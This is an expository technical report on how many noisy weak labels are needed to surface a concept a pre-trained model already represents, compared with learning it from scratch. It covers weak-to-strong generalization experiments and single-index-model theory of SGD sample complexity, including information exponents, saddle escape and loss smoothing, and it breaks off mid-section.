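# How many weak labels it takes to surface a concept a model already represents

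## The question, and the simplified model in which it can be answered

Pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, leaves the model with internal representations of many things that nobody set out to teach it. Only some of these show in its answers. To make another one show, a developer will usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. The labels come from people or other models, cost money, and are sometimes wrong. How many the developer needs depends on whether the model already represents the concept or has to learn it during fine-tuning, and we can use mathematics to learn a good deal about how much the two numbers differ.

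When a model reads a snippet of code, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Suppose a simple classifier can separate secure snippets from insecure ones using only these activations, but the model does little better than chance when asked whether a snippet is safe to run. The model's developer hires a reviewer who labels each snippet secure or insecure and is right 70% of the time. How many snippets does the reviewer have to label before the model's answers follow the distinction already present in its activations?

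Here the model represents the concept without using it. A better-tuned model might do both, leaving the developer nothing to do. A much smaller model might not represent the concept at all. No classifier could then recover the distinction from its activations, and the reviewer's marks would have to supply everything needed to build the concept. Researchers say a concept is elicited or surfaced if the model already represents it, and learned or taught if it doesn't. The reviewer's marks are weak labels in either case. If 30% of them are wrong at random, the flip rate η is 0.3. Real reviewers' errors are rarely random, which matters a good deal, but the simplified model starts with random flips.

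### Small models supervising large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI gave the question its present form in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They worried about a future model whose work people cannot check, such as an assistant that writes a million lines of intricate code. They list whether code has security holes among the things one would want to elicit from it. They had no such model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human.

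The procedure has three parts. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those weak labels. Then they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision, and called the result the ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

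PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A student that reaches the ceiling scores 1. EleutherAI, a research group that uses the same measure, points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, would score 0.

One of their side experiments used images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the test pictures correctly. The student was a linear classifier on top of a frozen network called DINO, which had learned from pictures without class labels. Trained on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 pictures, the student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7%. It gained 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 58%. With a larger DINO network, the student reached 64.2%, but its ceiling rose to 74.9% and its PGR fell to 41.5%, so a lower PGR does not necessarily mean a worse student. Because the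 DINO network was frozen, training could change only how the classifier used the existing features, which makes this an unusually clean case of surfacing.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 standard language tasks, which the researchers turned into yes/no questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even under very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, it fell as the student grew. On reward modelling, which involves predicting which of two chatbot answers a person prefers, students recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in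 its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. For the widest gap in size, this raised the median on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" hypothesizes that a student can beat the labels it learns from because a strong pre-trained model already has good representations of the relevant tasks, so the supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". The paper calls a concept salient when the model represents it in a way that makes it easy to elicit. The most telling evidence on the number of labels comes from a test on seven of the language tasks, in which the models were given five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and no training. For the largest models, this was competitive with full fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five examples seem very unlikely to have taught a model a concept it lacked.

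A linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's final activations, averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the tasks when trained on correct labels, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels averaged 82%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. They take this as a sign that weak labels make an existing concept more salient. They may well be right, but the fine-tuning also changed the activations, so by a strict definition part of what the probe found afterwards was not there before, at least not in linear form. The accuracy figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from surfacing an existing concept and how much from learning.

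Weak labels sometimes did harm. The pre-training data contained many chess games, and some students trained by much weaker supervisors played worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. More weak labels don't always help, either. When the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, a student with unlimited labels should learn to copy the pattern. In reward modelling, students far larger than their supervisors often began to lose accuracy before they had gone through the data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training on weak labels for too long, and gives theoretical bounds that tie the student's performance to the quality of the weak model.

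Burns and colleagues leave open what makes a concept easy or hard to elicit and how to define salience. Their main comparisons vary the sizes of the two models but use however many labels each dataset supplies (50,000 puzzles in chess). To find out how the number of labels needed depends on what the model already represents, we need a setting simple enough to calculate it.

### Learning as a search for a direction

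In the setting that theorists have settled on, an input is a list of d numbers, x, which one can picture as a point in d-dimensional space. A concept is a direction in that space, an arrow w* of length one. Multiply x and w* coordinate by coordinate, add up, and the result is the projection w*·x, which measures how far the input lies along the arrow. The label depends on the input through that one number:

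y = f(w*·x) + noise

This is a single-index model, and f is its link function. For a yes/no concept, f can be the sign function, with insecure code on one side of a dividing plane and secure code on the other. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) gives the effect of random mistakes on such labels. If the two answers are written as +1 and −1 and the labeller flips each one with probability η, the average label for a given x is (1 − 2η)·sign(w*·x). For the reviewer who is right 70% of the time, 1 − 2η is 0.4. The mistakes shrink the signal to 40% of its size but don't change its direction, so more labels can make up for them.

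A multi-index model has several hidden directions, and its link function takes the input's projection onto each one. Security is probably more like this, since a memory error and an unchecked database query have little in common.

The learner has a guess w, also of length one, and improves it by stochastic gradient descent. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard version, in which the coordinates of x are independent draws from a Gaussian (a bell curve). At each step the algorithm takes a fresh example and compares the prediction f(w·x) with the label. It moves w a little in the direction that lowers the loss on that example, with the step size γ controlling how far, and rescales w to length one. Because each example is used only once, the number of steps equals the number of labels, so a theorem about training time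 is also a theorem about how many labels are needed. Real fine-tuning can reuse examples. Burns and colleagues, for instance, went over their language data twice and their chess data five times.

Progress is measured by the overlap m = w·w*, the cosine of the angle between the guess w and the hidden direction w*. It is 1 when the two coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution in every direction, so the average loss depends on w only through m, as Bruna and Hsu show. The search is in d dimensions, but its loss landscape is therefore one-dimensional.

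Without prior information, w starts as a random arrow, and in many dimensions a random arrow is almost at right angles to any given one. If we choose coordinates so that w* is the first axis, m is the first coordinate of w. The squares of w's d coordinates add up to 1, and all axes are equivalent, so each square averages 1/d. The overlap m is therefore typically about 1/√d, positive or negative. For d = 1,000 that is about 0.03, or an angle of 88 degrees. A yes/no classifier with this overlap would agree with the true concept on 51% of inputs (own calculation, using the rule that for Gaussian inputs the fraction of disagreements is the angle divided by 180 degrees).

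Such a small overlap is a problem because the gradient's pull towards w* depends on m. For many link functions, the pull nearly vanishes as m approaches zero, while the noise from each example does not shrink. Bruna and Hsu call this region the "mediocrity zone". How long training stays there depends on the information exponent, a number determined by the shape of f.

In this model, surfacing a concept and learning it use the same labels and update rule, and differ only in where w starts. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats pre-training as whatever gives w an initial overlap that does not shrink as d grows. Without pre-training, the overlap starts at about 1/√d.

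Theorists then compute the sample complexity, the number of labelled examples that a method needs to reach a stated accuracy with high probability. They mostly report how it grows with d and drop constant factors, so "of order d" might mean 2d or 50d. At d = 1,000 the growth rate still matters more than most constants, because d² is 1,000 times d. The sample complexity depends on the method as well as the problem. Bruna and Hsu give about dr/ε² as the number of labels needed to locate r hidden directions to within an error ε, with no limit on computing time. The method that achieves this compares a vast grid of candidate subspaces, which is generally impractical, and for some link functions every known efficient method needs far more labels.

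### Why theorists use it for language models

Yao and colleagues represent a concept as a vector, partly for an empirical reason. Work on the linear representation hypothesis has found many high-level concepts laid out as directions in the activations of language models, where a linear probe can read them and where adding or subtracting the direction changes the output. The other reason is mathematical. Simpler models of learning, with fixed features and a convex loss, leave out the search for the right direction, which is where Yao and colleagues expect pre-training to make the difference.

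Preference training supplies a more direct argument. Developers commonly show raters two answers to the same prompt and train the model on the choices, assuming a known curve (usually the logistic one) that turns a difference in quality into a probability of being preferred. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops that assumption. He considers the model that would earn the highest reward, by the raters' hidden standard, while staying within a fixed distance of the pre-trained one. With the usual measure of distance, this best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

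(original probability) × exp(reward / β),

where β is a constant that the distance limit determines. Solve for the reward, and it equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the original one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For two answers to the same prompt that term cancels. The rater's choice therefore depends on the prompt and both answers only through a single number, the difference between two log-ratios, and the unknown link function absorbs β. That is a single-index model, whatever the curve looks like.

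In a simulation with 1,000 preference pairs, Kallus moved the true curve step by step away from the logistic one. The standard method, direct preference optimisation, got steadily worse. A method that estimated the curve from the data did best throughout.

The argument assumes that training can reach the best model. A more serious limitation is that its index is a complicated function of a whole network, while the theorems that count labels in powers of d require a linear index and Gaussian inputs. Kallus also gives guarantees, but they depend on how rich the class of candidate indices is and don't imply the simple model's powers of d. Yao and colleagues cite his result to support their choice of model, but it supports only the use of a single index, not the assumption of Gaussian inputs.

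The simple model leaves out depth, because its learner is a single vector w, or one layer of such vectors, while a language model has dozens of layers that change together. Much of the theory also studies a convenient variant of gradient descent that rescales w after every step, and in some settings this variant behaves differently from ordinary gradient descent. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) partly addresses both gaps by proving lower bounds on the number of steps ordinary gradient descent needs and by considering deep networks. A lower bound gives only a minimum, so a deep network it covers may need many more steps.

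The assumption that inputs are Gaussian is more obviously false. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) shows that, in the limit of large d, training from a random start follows the same path for other input distributions, as long as the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and variance one. Real activations don't meet these conditions. They vary enormously along a few directions and little along the rest, which Yao and colleagues model by stretching the Gaussian along one axis. Bruna and Hsu count the reliance on Gaussian inputs among the critical drawbacks of the methods they survey.

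The simple model also differs from a language model in its output: it returns one number, while a language model returns a probability for every possible next token at each step. Burns and colleagues removed most of this difference on their language tasks by replacing the model's output layer with a two-way classifier, so the theory fits that experiment better than it fits a model writing code. In their chess task, the student had to produce the move itself, and the results were less consistent, but chess differs from the language tasks in so many other ways that the output format may not be the reason.

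### What x stands for

In the equation y = f(w*·x) + noise, x can be the raw input (the characters or tokens of the code) or the activations that a pre-trained model computes from that input. The choice of x can make a hard problem easy without changing the labels.

For example, suppose a code snippet is faulty if it takes a lock on some shared data and never releases it, or releases a lock it never took. Let x₁ be +1 if the code takes a lock and −1 if it doesn't, and define x₂ the same way for releasing. Assume the two are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The snippet is faulty exactly when x₁x₂ = −1. Half of the snippets that take a lock are faulty, and so are half of those that don't, and the same holds for releasing. In the raw input, the label therefore depends on two hidden directions, neither of which correlates with it on its own. But if one of the model's activations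 already encodes the mismatch, the label depends on that activation alone, and a simple statistic, the average of label times activation, will identify it.

Bruna and Hsu write the general version as y = g(Φ(x)), where Φ is a feature map that turns raw inputs into a more useful form. They mention the hypothesis that large networks hold such maps in their intermediate layers. A learner that starts from Φ(x) only has to learn g.

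How many labels the last step takes depends on what the developer still doesn't know. The figures below are this report's own calculations, and they assume that the reviewer is right 70% of the time and makes random mistakes. If the developer knows which direction in the activations carries the concept, but not which end means "insecure", a majority vote over 25 labels identifies the right end 98% of the time. If the direction could lie anywhere among 1,000 activations, all equally variable and Gaussian, averaging label times activation takes about 5,200 labels to produce a classifier as accurate as the reviewer, and about 42,000 to produce one that is right 86% of the time. The model represents the concept in both cases, yet the number of labels needed ranges from 25 to about 42,000. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so if the concept lies along one of these, the number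 needed should often fall somewhere in between.

The theoretical literature has the same ambiguity. Yao and colleagues describe their stretched Gaussian as representing a pre-trained model's representation space, with the concept along the stretched axis. They then show that training from a random start fails in that space, and present this as what happens to a model without pre-training. But a model without pre-training would not have that space. Taken literally, the result is about a model that already represents the concept but whose readout starts at random. A theorem about learning the concept from scratch would have to take x to be the code itself.

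## The cost of learning a direction from scratch

A learner with no useful representation has to work from the raw input, and its initial guess has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the target direction. The number of labels gradient descent then needs depends on the link function f. It is about d for some links and about d² or d³ for others, which at d = 1,000 means a million or a billion. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) traced this difference to a property of f they call the information exponent, which can be calculated in a few lines of algebra for simple links.

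### The information exponent

The definition uses the Hermite polynomials, a family with one member for each degree. After the constant 1, the first three are

He₁(z) = z,  He₂(z) = z² − 1,  He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

They suit Gaussian inputs because, when z follows a standard bell curve, the product of two different members averages to zero. They therefore behave like perpendicular axes, and any ordinary link function splits into a weighted sum of them. The Hermite coefficient of degree j measures how much of He_j the link contains:

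c_j = average of f(z)·He_j(z)

The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which c_j is not zero. Degree zero doesn't count because c₀ is the average label, which carries no information about where w* points.

To compute k by hand, one needs only the averages of the powers of z. Odd powers average to zero, while z², z⁴ and z⁶ average to 1, 3 and 15. Take f(z) = z³ − 3z. Its c₁ is the average of z⁴ − 3z², which is 3 − 3 = 0. Its c₂ contains only odd powers, so it is zero too. Its c₃ is the average of z⁶ − 6z⁴ + 9z², which is 15 − 18 + 9 = 6, so k = 3. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table (own calculation):

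| Link f(z) | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z² − 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| sign(z), a yes/no threshold | 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | 1 |

The yes/no threshold has k = 1, the class that needs the fewest labels. Flipping each label at random with probability η multiplies every coefficient by 1 − 2η. The zero coefficients stay zero, so k doesn't change. For the reviewer who is right 70% of the time, c₁ falls from 0.80 to 0.32. Ben Arous and colleagues show that every strictly increasing link also has k = 1.

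Small changes to a link can move it to another class. The plain cube z³ has c₁ = 3 and therefore k = 1, but subtracting 3z removes the part that correlates with z and raises k to 3. Links with large k can look ordinary. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (Wei, Damian and Lee, 2026) lists z²·exp(−z²), a smooth bounded curve with two humps, as an example with k = 4. A yes/no concept has k = 3 if the answer is "yes" when the projection lies above 1.18 or between −1.18 and 0, and "no" elsewhere (own calculation).

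Few people would care about a concept with such bands. Higher exponents arise more naturally when a label depends on a combination of features. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* extends the definition to several hidden directions. In one example, the label is the product of p smooth, bounded functions, each with average zero and each depending on a different perpendicular direction, and the exponent is p. The faulty use of a lock is close to the case p = 2. A bug that appears whenever an odd number of four independent conditions hold would have k = 4 in a Gaussian version.

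### Escaping the saddle

The exponent matters because it determines how flat the loss is where training begins. The model's prediction depends on the projection w·x, and the label depends on w*·x. Both projections are standard Gaussians, and the correlation between them is the overlap m. For two such variables, the product of their He_j values averages j!·m^j, while products of different degrees average to zero. Damian and colleagues use this to write the average loss as a function of m alone:

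average loss = constant − (c₁²·m + c₂²·m²/2! + c₃²·m³/3! + …)

Every coefficient below degree k is zero. For small m, the lowest remaining power dominates, so the loss is roughly a constant minus a multiple of m^k. At d = 1,000, a random start has m ≈ 0.03, so m² is about 0.001 and m³ about 0.00003. When k is 2 or more, the slope at m = 0 is zero even though the loss is far from its minimum. Training therefore starts near a saddle, and the loss around it is flatter when k is larger.

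How long does it take to leave? The argument that follows combines the informal derivations of Ben Arous and colleagues and Damian and colleagues, and ignores constant factors. The slope of m^k is proportional to m^(k−1), so an update with step size γ raises the overlap by about

γ·m^(k−1).

If examples carried no noise, the learner could choose a huge γ and finish quickly. But the gradient from a single example is a vector with d coordinates of ordinary size, so its length is about √d, and nearly all of it points in directions that have nothing to do with w*. Each update adds a random sideways piece of length γ√d to w. Rescaling w to length one then shrinks everything, the overlap included, by a fraction of about γ²d/2. The overlap grows only if the gain exceeds this loss:

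γ·m^(k−1) > γ²·d·m/2,  which means  γ < 2·m^(k−2)/d.

For k ≥ 3, the limit on step size is tightest at the beginning, when m ≈ d^(−1/2), where it is about d^(−k/2). For k = 2, m cancels and the limit is about 1/d throughout. For k = 1, the limit matters only near the end, when m approaches 1, and is again about 1/d there.

The number of steps follows from the gain per step. With k = 1 the overlap rises by about γ each time, so reaching a sizeable overlap takes 1/γ steps, or about d. With k = 2 it grows by a fixed percentage, like money at compound interest, and getting from m₀ to a sizeable overlap takes ln(1/m₀)/γ steps, or about d log d. With k ≥ 3 the growth rate itself starts out tiny, and the escape takes about

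1/(γ·m₀^(k−2)) = d^(k/2) · d^((k−2)/2) = d^(k−1) steps.

The label counts are the same.

The noise also has a component along w*. Each example randomly moves the overlap up or down by an amount of order γ, and over T steps these movements add up to about γ√T. With the step size and duration just found, that total is d^(−1/2), the same size as the initial overlap. So luck can make one run noticeably faster than another, but it doesn't change the power of d. With a larger step, the random movements would outweigh the initial overlap.

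Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these powers are right. With far fewer than d labels for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 or d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, the overlap stays near zero throughout training, at least for the step sizes their theorem covers. With more labels than that (by a factor of log d for k = 2 and (log d)² for k ≥ 3), it converges to 1. The result assumes that the initial overlap is positive, as it is for half of random starts. When k is even this hardly matters, because the link gives the same output for w* and its opposite, and training finds one or the other. When k is odd and at least 3, a guess that starts with negative overlap moves quickly towards zero overlap and slows down there.

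*On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* (Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig, 2023) derives the same escape times, up to logarithms, without requiring exactly Gaussian inputs. The result requires the pull towards w* to grow at least as fast as a power of m once the overlap has left a narrow band around zero. Some non-Gaussian inputs provably meet this condition, including those distributed the same way in every direction. For inputs that are only approximately symmetric, the guarantee covers k = 1 and k = 2, so the slower cases, where k is 3 or more, depend more heavily on the idealised data.

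A derivation that tracks the average gain can be accurate even when noise dominates each individual step. *Escaping mediocrity* (Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) examined two-layer networks in a case where the escape takes about d log d examples, and a calculation that left out the randomness still gave a good estimate of the escape time.

### Why nearly all the labels go into the search

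Ben Arous and colleagues divide training into a search phase, during which the overlap is still tiny, and a descent phase, which raises it from a moderate value to nearly 1. The descent phase needs at most a constant times d labels for any exponent k. When k = 3, the search phase needs about d² labels, so the descent phase's share of the total approaches zero as d grows. The two phases need comparable numbers of labels only when k = 1.

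The growth rule shows why the search uses so many of its labels early. For k = 3 and a fixed step size, each doubling of the overlap takes half as many labels as the one before. The first doubling, from 0.03 to 0.06 at d = 1,000, therefore uses half of the labels in the search. For k = 4 it uses three quarters (own calculation). After the first doubling, the loss for the link z³ − 3z has fallen only about 0.025% of the way to its minimum, because the improvement is proportional to m³. Someone watching the loss would see a flat line and might reasonably conclude that training wasn't working.

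In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues started from random directions and supplied 300,000 examples for the link z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. In both cases, training used almost all of the data to reach a sizable overlap, and the four runs for each link took visibly different paths. When they instead started from an overlap of 0.5 and supplied 1.5 million examples for each link, both converged rapidly and the runs stayed close to the path of noise-free gradient descent. From this start, z³ − 3z was not much harder to learn than z².

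### Starting with some overlap

Most of the saddle derivation does not depend on where w starts. If the overlap begins at m₀ and k ≥ 3, the largest safe step is about m₀^(k−2)/d, and the escape takes about 1/(γ·m₀^(k−2)) steps. Together these give

labels needed ≈ d · m₀^(−2(k−2)).

Setting m₀ = d^(−1/2) recovers d^(k−1). Damian and colleagues reach the same formula by a slightly different route, in which the step size grows as the overlap does and the overlap gains m^(2k−3)/d per step. (Their text prints the exponent as −2(k−1), but solving their equation gives −2(k−2), the only value consistent with their own d^(k−1).)

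An independent result agrees with the formula between the two extremes. Wei and colleagues use another method to reach an overlap of about d^(−1/4), then switch to ordinary online gradient descent, which needs about d^(k/2) further examples. Putting m₀ = d^(−1/4) into the formula gives the same number, d · d^((k−2)/2) = d^(k/2).

The table applies the formula to inputs with 1,000 equally variable coordinates. It uses d·ln(1/m₀) for k = 2 and d for k = 1, and ignores constants (own calculation).

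| Information exponent | Random start (m₀ ≈ 0.03) | m₀ = 0.1 | m₀ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| k = 2 | 3,500 | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| k = 3 | 1 million | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| k = 4 | 1 billion | 10 million | 120,000 |

The comparisons between columns are more reliable than the individual entries. For k = 1, the table lists 1,000 labels, but matching the accuracy of the reviewer who is right 70% of the time took about 5,200. Real constants will differ from row to row.

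An overlap of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, and a yes/no classifier with that overlap would agree with the true concept on only about 60% of inputs. Starting from this overlap still cuts the number of labels by a factor of 90 for k = 3 and about 8,000 for k = 4. If the true starting overlap m₀ is half of what the developer believes, the developer needs 4 times as many labels as expected for k = 3 and 16 times as many for k = 4.

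For k = 1, a head start reduces the number of labels needed by little more than a constant factor. This applies to the reviewer's yes/no labels, because a threshold on a single direction has k = 1. If the insecure snippets lay on one side of a dividing plane in the raw input, learning the concept from scratch would also take a number of labels proportional to d, and the model would gain little from already representing it. Surfacing a concept takes far fewer labels than learning it when the concept is a complicated function of the raw input, as security surely is.

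Pre-training could narrow that gap by giving w a warm start, meaning an overlap that doesn't shrink as d grows, though how it might do this is a separate question. It could also supply new coordinates that lower the exponent, as in the lock example, where k falls from 2 to 1.

With a warm start, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to d rather than to a higher power of d. At m₀ = 0.3 and k = 3, going from 1,000 coordinates to 10,000 raises the count from 11,000 to 110,000. Even a roughly correct guess can be wrong in d − 1 other directions, and every example adds noise in all of them. High accuracy requires still more labels, and Damian and colleagues need about d/ε in their final stage to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that every method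 needs at least order d examples, since the direction consists of about d unknown numbers. Reducing the factor of d requires outside knowledge that confines w* to fewer dimensions.

These results assume that the learner knows the link function. Ben Arous and colleagues also consider a learner that fits one link, g, to labels generated by another, f. The loss then depends on the product of the two links' Hermite coefficients at each degree, so a degree missing from either link contributes nothing. If f's lowest-degree nonzero coefficient is at degree 2, but the lowest degree that f and g share is 4, the effective exponent rises from 2 to 4.

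In a worse case, a learner fits a straight line to labels generated by z² − 1. The loss is then the same for every w, so neither more labels nor a better start will help. A linear probe has this problem when features matter only through their squares or products. In another example from the same paper, f and g agree at degree 2 but have opposite signs at degree 4, and the overlap settles at 0.71. A model that began with an overlap of 0.9 would fall to 0.71 if trained for long enough (own calculation).

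### Smoothing the loss

The figure d^(k−1) is for plain online gradient descent. Damian and colleagues reduced it to about d^(k/2) by changing the loss. Their algorithm follows the average loss over a ring of points around w, rather than the loss at w. Each point comes from adding λ times a random perpendicular unit vector to w and rescaling the result to length one. The best choice is λ = d^(1/4). At d = 1,000, λ is about 5.6, so the algorithm averages over points far from w, about 80 degrees away (own calculation).

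Averaging the loss over the ring works because it changes how the pull towards w* depends on m. The term m^k in the loss becomes an average of (m + λ·r)^k, divided by about λ^k, where r is the overlap between the random arrow and w*. Odd powers of r cancel because r is as often negative as positive, but even powers remain because r² is always positive and averages about 1/d. The original pull was proportional to m^(k−1). After averaging, the pull doesn't depend on m when k is odd, and is proportional to m when k is even. Averaging also reduces the noise more than the signal.

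Smoothing helps until the overlap reaches d^(−1/4), about 0.18 at d = 1,000. After that it makes no difference, and by the formula above plain gradient descent needs about d^(k/2) additional labels. Damian and colleagues tested the prediction for k = 3, 4 and 5, with d ranging from 256 to 8,192. They counted the examples needed to raise the overlap from d^(−1/2) to about 0.71, repeating each run with ten random seeds. In all three cases, the count grew as a power of d with an exponent close to k/2.

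Smoothing narrows the gap between surfacing a direction and learning it from scratch. At d = 1,000, ignoring constants, it reduces the number of labels needed to learn from scratch from a million to about 32,000 for k = 3, and from a billion to a million for k = 4. A model that starts at an overlap of 0.3 is already past the region where smoothing helps, so it still needs about 11,000 labels for k = 3 and 120,000 for k = 4. Its advantage shrinks from a factor of 90 to about 3 for k = 3, and from about 8,000 to about 8 for k = 4 (own calculation). The advantage still grows with d, but much of the gap in the earlier table arises because plain gradient descent is inefficient near the saddle. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives the same two rates, d^(k−1) for plain online gradient descent and d^(k/2) after smoothing.

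Damian and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of examples needed by methods that use the labels only through correlations, meaning averages of the label times some function of the input. Such a method needs each average to within about d^(−k/4), up to logarithms, unless it requests exponentially many of them. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, so n must be at least about d^(k/2). Smoothed gradient descent achieves this bound, so it is the best possible method of this kind.

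The bound is not a strict limit on real training. Its proof allows worst-case errors in the averages, whereas the errors in real training are random, and converting error size to a number of examples relies on a rule of thumb. Lee and colleagues point out that the bound does not cover gradient descent that reuses its examples, because a second pass can extract more from a label than its correlation with the input. For such methods, the relevant quantity is the generative exponent, the smallest information exponent obtainable by first applying some function to the labels.

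Nobody smooths the loss explicitly when fine-tuning a language model, so it matters whether more familiar techniques have the same effect. Wei and colleagues analysed gradient descent with added random noise, using the average of all the parameter settings it passes through instead of the last one. This method needs about d^(k/2) examples for even k. For odd k it needs √d times as many, or about d^(k/2) if it is followed by ordinary gradient descent. During the noisy run, w never leaves the region where its overlap with w* is tiny, but its average points towards w*. They conjecture that ordinary gradient descent on small batches would be noisy enough without added noise.

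### Ordinary gradient descent

The lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues for k ≥ 3 covers only small steps and only the variant of gradient descent that rescales w. Ordinary training often takes larger steps, but *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* shows that this doesn't let it escape the saddle sooner in a broad class of networks. With one fresh example per update and step sizes up to about d^(−1/2), ordinary gradient descent still needs about d^(k−1) examples when k ≥ 2 and about d when k = 1, up to logarithmic factors.

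The proof treats early training as a random walk. For a single neuron, each update multiplies the current input by a number that depends on the error and adds the result to the weights. When the pull towards w* is negligible, the weights are their starting values plus a long sum of randomly scaled inputs. This sum grows about equally in all d directions, so its overlap with any particular direction stays near 1/√d. The hard part is showing that this still holds when the multipliers depend on the inputs and on all earlier steps.

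The argument requires that rare, very large updates not dominate the sum. The paper proves this for two-layer networks with common activation functions. For deep networks it assumes this, and it also requires d to be much larger than the width of the first layer. It uses a correlation loss and considers only bounded target functions, which excludes z³ − 3z but includes z²·exp(−z²), where k = 4 and training therefore needs about d³ examples. According to the paper, larger batches should reduce the number of updates but not the number of examples. The bound also assumes that the first layer starts from random weights, so it doesn't apply to a pre-trained model that begins with an overlap of 0.3.

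## Why the exponent depends on the labels and the algorithm

When the link is He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, the Hermite polynomial of degree 4, plain online gradient descent needs about d³ labels, or a billion at d = 1,000. For the same concept and data, a learner that squares each label before using it needs only about d, up to a logarithmic factor. The information exponent measures how hard a link is for a learner that uses labels only through their correlation with the input, and the same link may be much easier for other learners. For many numerical labels, changing the learner can therefore close part of the gap between surfacing and learning without any pre-training. This does not work for yes/no labels such as the code reviewer's.

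### Transforming the labels

With the link He₄, a label exceeds 3 only when the projection z is above 2.45 or below −2.45, which happens for about 1.4% of inputs. For those inputs, z² averages about 7.8, while the squared projection on any perpendicular direction still averages 1 (own calculation). A learner could therefore find w* by keeping only the examples with labels above 3 and looking for the direction along which their inputs vary most.

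Squaring the labels works for a similar reason, since it gives extreme labels more weight. The averages of z², z⁴, z⁶, z⁸ and z¹⁰ are 1, 3, 15, 105 and 945, so the average of He₄(z)²·(z² − 1) is 216 − 24 = 192. This coefficient was zero for the original labels, so squaring lowers the exponent from 4 to 2. No function of the labels can lower it to 1, because He₄ has the same value at z and −z, so the product of z with any function of He₄ averages to zero.

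*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent k* as the smallest information exponent obtainable by applying a function to the labels. It also gives an equivalent definition that is often easier to use, in which k* is the lowest k ≥ 1 such that He_k(z), averaged over inputs that share a label, is nonzero for some labels. For polynomial links, k* is at most 2, and it equals 2 only if the polynomial is even. The link He₃ is odd, and cubing its labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1, because the average of He₃(z)³·z is 324 (own calculation).

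In a more extreme example from the same paper, the label is z multiplied by independent random noise with mean zero. The average label is then zero for every value of z, so correlations with the label contain no information about z and the information exponent is infinite. But the average squared label is z², so k* = 2.

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove that statistical query methods, which use the data only through approximate averages of functions of the input and the label, need about d^(k*/2) labels when k* is at least 2. They also give an efficient algorithm that needs no more than that. For k* = 1 the number is about d. The lower bound relies on the same rule of thumb as the earlier bound for correlations. Some other methods need fewer labels when the link is periodic and the labels are noise-free, but weak labels are noisy, so these methods are unlikely to help.

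Transforming the labels doesn't always lower the exponent. The link z²·exp(−z²) has k* = 4, the same as its information exponent, and for any k there is a smooth, bounded link with k* = k.

### Reused batches and larger steps

Nobody squares the labels when fine-tuning a language model, but two gradient steps on the same example can have the same effect. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron that predicts σ(w·x) and starts from w = 0. The first step adds γσ′(0)·y·x to w. When the same example comes round again, the neuron's input w·x is no longer zero but γσ′(0)·|x|²·y, which depends on the label. The second step therefore adds

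γ · y · σ′(γσ′(0)·|x|²·y) · x.

Since |x|² is about d, a step size γ of about 1/d makes the quantity inside σ′ neither tiny nor huge. The update then multiplies x by a nonlinear function of y, which contains y², y³ and higher powers, even though the loss is unchanged. If the second step used a fresh example x′, x·x′ would replace |x|², and the effect would be much weaker because x·x′ is only about √d in size.

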